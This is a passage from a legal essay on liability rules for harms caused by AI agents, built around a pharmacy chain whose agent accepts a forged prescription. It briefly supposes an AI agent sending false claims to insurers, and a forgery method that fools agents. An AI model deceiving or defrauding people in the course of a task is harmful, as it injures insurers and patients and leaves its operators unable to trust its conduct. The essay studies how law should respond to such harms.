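3. **Absolute liability offenses.** Proof of the act is enough. The legislature must have made this clear, and courts consider the wording, the subject, the penalty and the rest of the regulatory scheme.

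An employer can use the defense if it set up a proper system to prevent the offense and took reasonable steps to make sure it worked. The court looks at the care taken by the people who direct the company, so one careless employee does not defeat the defense. This suits AI well because a court would only need to decide whether the pharmacy chain had chosen, tested and supervised its agent properly, not whether the agent was "careless" in accepting a forged signature.

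The duty continues when a company hires a contractor. Dickson thought a householder who pays for garbage collection could hardly be guilty if the collector dumps the garbage in a river. A large corporation that gives its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced local firm would probably be in a very different position, and a city can control its contractors through contracts and by-laws. Dickson quoted an English judge's warning that punishing someone for the act of a person they cannot influence amounts to "pouncing on the most convenient victim". By this reasoning, the pharmacy chain must supervise what its rented agent releases, but it should not be liable for a hidden flaw that only the vendor could find.

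The court ordered a new trial because the city had offered no evidence on due diligence, so the judgment does not settle how much supervision would have been enough.

Much also depends on which class an offense falls into. Dickson described an Ontario driver named Hickey, who was speeding because of a faulty speedometer, a fault that a police test confirmed. One court accepted his honest and reasonable mistake as a defense, but the province's Court of Appeal restored his conviction because it held that speeding was an absolute liability offense. Like Miller, the Minnesota driver who spilled his coffee, Hickey could fairly complain if only robotaxi companies had a due diligence defense to speeding.

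### Failing to prevent fraud

Britain has applied a similar structure to a much more serious kind of wrongdoing. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organization commits an offense, punishable by a fine, if an employee, agent or other person performing services for it commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or, in some cases, its clients. The organization has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any.

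An organization normally counts as large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. The offense came into force on September 1, 2025, according to Mondaq's *Failure to prevent fraud reasonable procedures guidance published*.

The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), gives the example of a head of payroll who diverts pension contributions to other projects within the company and records them as paid. A prosecutor need not show that any director knew of the fraud, but must prove the fraud itself to the criminal standard, even if nobody has prosecuted the head of payroll. The company must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable. The Home Office suggests six elements: commitment from senior management, a risk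 assessment, procedures in proportion to the risk, due diligence, communication (including training), and monitoring.

The offense is strict in that it requires no proof of the company's own state of mind, but a dishonest person must still have committed the fraud. That makes it unsuitable for autonomous AI as it stands. If the pharmacy chain's AI agent began sending false claims to insurers and nobody at the chain knew, no person would have committed fraud, so the chain would not be guilty of failing to prevent it.

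### Slabe's offense for AI companies

Under Slabe's August 2026 proposal, the prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute and that the defendant developed and deployed the system, but not that any person acted dishonestly. Deployment would include internal use, so the law would cover laboratories that test their own models. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

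Slabe calls this "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". He expects few convictions and mainly wants companies to take more care because a court may examine their safeguards in public. For the same reason, he prefers a new offense to Mihailis Diamantis's idea of treating a company's AI as its employee. Under that idea, the AI's act would become the company's act, and the quality of the safeguards would not affect guilt. With a new offense, prosecutors would also not need to fit the AI's behavior into the definition of an existing crime such as hacking.

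The pharmacy chain would not be guilty under this proposal, because it did not develop its agent and the unopened box harmed nobody. The harm threshold would also exclude some of the near misses that Slabe worries about. To cover ordinary deployers, a legislature would have to change "developed and deployed" to "deployed" and require a violation instead of harm.

Slabe accepts strict liability for regulatory failures, but he gives several reasons for not extending it to his new offense.

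One objection is that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. But *Staples* left Congress free to expressly remove the need for a guilty mind. This is a good answer on Congress's power, but it doesn't show that Congress should use it. Slabe is thinking of attacks on hospital networks and power grids, for which a modest fine would be too light.

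He also argues that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. A legislature could respond by giving the offense a neutral name and a small fine, so that a conviction condemned nobody. That might work for a forged prescription, but if an AI system shut down a hospital, the public would treat a conviction as condemnation whatever the offense was called.

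His most interesting argument concerns the benefits of AI. He writes that strict liability usually applies to activities with a narrow benefit, such as transporting nuclear waste, so society loses little if it deters some of them. This is doubtful as a description of criminal law, because the classic strict liability offenses concern food and medicine, which everyone needs. Economists would add that a penalty equal to the expected harm should deter only uses worth less than the harm they cause.

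Slabe could reply that a company does not receive all the benefits of its AI. Suppose that for each prescription, an agent saves a pharmacy $1 and patients $5 worth of waiting, but causes $2 of expected harm. If the pharmacy has to pay for all the harm and cannot charge patients for the time they save, it will stop using the agent, and society will lose a net benefit of $4 per prescription. This reply is strong only where the company cannot charge for most of the benefit.

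Finally, Slabe mentions the "political messiness" of passing a strict criminal offense. In 2024, the British Parliament approved civil penalties for self-driving vehicles' infractions with no due diligence defense. This only partly addresses his concern, because the penalties are not criminal.

### What Singapore considered

In 2017, an automatically driven train in Singapore hit a stationary one, injuring 38 people. Investigators found no human error. A protective feature on the stationary train had unexpectedly been disabled, so the moving train's system registered the stationary train as half its actual length. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) cites this accident as an example of harm from automated systems. In cases like this, a prosecutor who must prove negligence may be unable to identify anyone to charge.

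The report discusses several solutions without recommending any. One follows Singapore's workplace safety law, which requires employers to take all reasonably practicable measures. Once the prosecutor shows an apparent breach of that duty, the employer must show that it took those measures. The prosecutor need not trace the harm precisely to a particular failure, which is a considerable advantage when the cause lies somewhere inside a complicated AI system.

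Slabe's offense would apply to companies that both develop and deploy a system. The Singapore model would place the duty on whoever is best able to prevent the danger, judged by its resources and by whether it can repair the system, shape how people use it, or change it through remote updates. For the forged prescription, that might be the vendor rather than the pharmacy chain. The Singapore model probably divides responsibility better, but a company should be able to learn of its duty before a court rules on it. A statute would therefore have to name the responsible company in each field.

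The committee also discussed two offenses that Singapore's Penal Code Review Committee had drafted in 2018. The first would apply to anyone who made, altered or used a computer program so rashly or negligently as to endanger life or be likely to injure someone, even if nobody was hurt. The second would apply to a person in control of a program who knew it was likely to cause harm and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. The first offense would cover near misses that Slabe's threshold excludes, but the prosecutor would still have to prove rashness or negligence. The drafters thought legislation was premature, partly because it might drive AI companies away.

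The Academy's committee shared that worry. It thought a burden as heavy as workplace safety law's might be justified only in exceptional cases, where the risk of serious harm is acute and the public strongly wants someone held responsible. On that view, a pharmacy's strong painkillers might qualify, but a bakery's purchasing agent would not.

### Why some European fines require fault

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, only if the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". This requires fault even though a regulator imposes the fine without a criminal trial, a setting where strict liability might seem natural.

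The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for data protection in its *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of December 2023. The Berlin data protection authority had fined Deutsche Wohnen, a landlord, more than €14 million over its storage of tenants' personal data. A German court asked whether a breach was enough for a fine or whether the company had to be at fault. The Court of Justice held that an authority can impose a fine only if it establishes that the infringement was intentional or negligent.

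But it did not require the authority to identify the employee responsible or show that management knew. The authority need only show that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realized it was breaking the regulation. This standard avoids much of the problem AI creates for ordinary criminal law, while still protecting a company that was not at fault.

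Deployers fall under a different part of the AI Act, Article 99, under which national authorities fine them for breaching their own duties under the Act. Article 99 does not make fault a condition, but it lists the intentional or negligent character of the infringement as a factor authorities must consider. The court relied on a similar list in the data protection regulation when it required fault in *Deutsche Wohnen*, so it might well require fault for deployers too. On the other hand, the AI Act's drafters wrote an explicit fault requirement into Article 101 and left it out of Article 99, and a similar contrast decided *Storkwain*.

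### Strict penalties without a conviction

Other legislatures may still choose strict administrative penalties. In *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Canato (2025) favors strict liability outside criminal law for breaches of technical, ethical and safety standards. She thinks criminal courts are too slow, and that guilt is often impossible to prove beyond a reasonable doubt when many companies have contributed to an AI system. She would add restorative justice, in which the people involved discuss what happened and how to repair the harm.

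Her proposal penalizes the breach of a standard, which is easier on careful companies than penalizing every bad result. If the standard requires the pharmacy chain to keep its agent's logs for two years, the chain can comply by keeping them, but no amount of care can guarantee compliance with a rule against ever accepting a forged prescription. Strict liability is therefore much less troubling for the log-keeping rule, and a regulator can check compliance with it before anyone presents a forgery.

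An administrative penalty also spares the chain a conviction, but a court may treat a heavy penalty as criminal whatever the statute calls it. A legislature could impose a modest strict penalty for every unlawful sale and reserve a criminal offense, with a due diligence defense, for serious cases. The Singapore Academy of Law also mentions suspending a license as an alternative to prosecution. Suspension could stop a dangerous agent quickly but would be a harsh response to one well-made forgery.

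### The forged prescription under three rules

Under full strict liability, the court convicts if the prosecutor proves that the chain sold the painkillers and that the prescription was forged. The court considers the chain's tests only when deciding the sentence.

With a due diligence defense, the prosecutor proves the same two facts and the chain presents its tests. The chain would also have to show that it kept checking the agent after launch, because the defense requires a proper system that keeps working. This gives the chain a reason to monitor its agent, whereas full strict liability can discourage monitoring. The chain might still lose if the vendor holds the most important records and refuses to share them, so a sensible chain would demand access before signing the contract.

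Under a negligence rule, the prosecutor must also prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the chain failed to take reasonable care, and the chain would almost certainly be acquitted. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, explain why negligence is hard to establish for AI. A court must decide, for example, whether a person should have foreseen the specific harm or only a general risk. The chain knew that its agent would miss some forgeries, but it may have had no way to foresee this one.

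A hypothetical example shows the errors each rule produces. One hundred pharmacy chains each fill a forged prescription, 60 after taking reasonable care and 40 without it. Of the careful chains, 45 can prove they were careful, and the other 15 cannot because they kept poor records. Five of the careless chains have paperwork that would convince a court they were careful. Prosecutors can prove carelessness against 20 of the careless chains and none of the careful ones.

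| | Full strict liability | Due diligence defense | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The state must prove** | The unlawful sale | The unlawful sale | The unlawful sale and a lack of reasonable care |
| **The chain can escape by** | Disputing the sale | Disputing the sale or proving reasonable care | Disputing the sale or raising a reasonable doubt about its carelessness |
| **If nobody can prove anything about care** | The chain loses | The chain loses | The chain wins |
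| **Careful chains convicted, of 60** | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| **Careless chains acquitted, of 40** | 0 | 5 | 20 |

A defender of full strict liability would not call its 60 convictions mistakes, because the sale alone is the offense. For anyone who thinks care should matter, the other two rules each produce 20 mistakes, but of different kinds. Most people think convicting an innocent defendant is worse than acquitting a guilty one, which favors negligence where a conviction carries a serious stigma. For a moderate civil penalty, the two kinds of mistake are closer in importance, and the defense has the advantage of making 35 careless chains pay instead of 20.

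Better records would shrink the difference between the defense and the negligence rule. If every chain had to keep complete logs and test results, more of the careful chains could prove their care, and prosecutors could prove more of the careless ones negligent. With perfect evidence, the two rules would give the same result in all 100 cases, while full strict liability would still convict the 60 careful chains. A legislature might therefore achieve more by requiring good records than by deciding who has the burden of proof.

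### Reasonable care when the tests keep changing

Both the defense and the negligence rule depend on what counts as "reasonable care", which can change within months for AI. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its agent in January against every kind of forgery then known. In March, researchers publish a method of altering a scanned signature that fools most such agents. The vendor releases a test for it in May, and in June a forger uses the method at one of the chain's branches. By the trial two years later, every pharmacy runs that test automatically.

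It is fair to judge the chain by the standards of June, when the violation took place. The chain was careful by January's standards but looks hopelessly careless by those at the time of the trial. Section 199 takes the same approach, since its defense depends on the procedures the organization had when the fraud took place. The court would have to decide how quickly a careful pharmacy would have learned of the March discovery and run the May test. Before May no test existed, but the chain could have asked its pharmacists to check every sale of strong painkillers. Reasonable care may mean giving the agent less to do when nobody knows how to test for a danger.

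Judges can find it hard to set aside what they know by the time of the trial. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article on Canadian law since *Sault Ste. Marie*, examines courts' use of hindsight and contrasts it with the position of businesses that must design systems for events nobody has yet seen. Industry practice is also an imperfect guide, because a whole industry can be careless. In April 2026, an AI laboratory might have argued that it was normal to trust a contractor's word that a hacking test was cut off from the internet. That argument became much weaker after the intrusions became public in July.

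A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of required tests, but the Singapore Academy of Law doubts that lawmakers could write one standard for every use of AI, especially in fields that change quickly. The Home Office's guidance on fraud does not set a fixed standard. A company that departs from the guidance may still have a defense, and following it exactly may not be enough if the company ignored an unusual risk in its own business. The Home Office also warns that a court may reject the defense if the company has not reviewed its risk assessment recently enough, but sets no deadline for the review.

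The UK law reformers who worked on self-driving vehicles preferred more certainty. As the Singapore Academy of Law describes their proposal, a company that complied with an official safety scheme and acted honestly would not be blamed for a bad outcome. That certainty would appeal to a company deciding whether to use AI. But if a test goes out of date within months, a company that passed it could remain protected long after people had learned how to beat it.

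Expiring approvals would be a reasonable compromise. A regulator could treat a pharmacy as careful for 90 days after its agent passed the current test, unless the pharmacy learned of a weakness the test had missed. The chain in the example would have lost this protection in April at the latest, and earlier if it had read the researchers' paper.

A six-person bakery cannot be expected to read research papers or repeat tests every 90 days. Section 199 leaves out most small organizations, and even a large one has a defense if it proves that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any procedures. A similar rule for AI could require the bakery only to install the vendor's updates, follow the vendor's warnings and keep the agent away from passwords it doesn't need.
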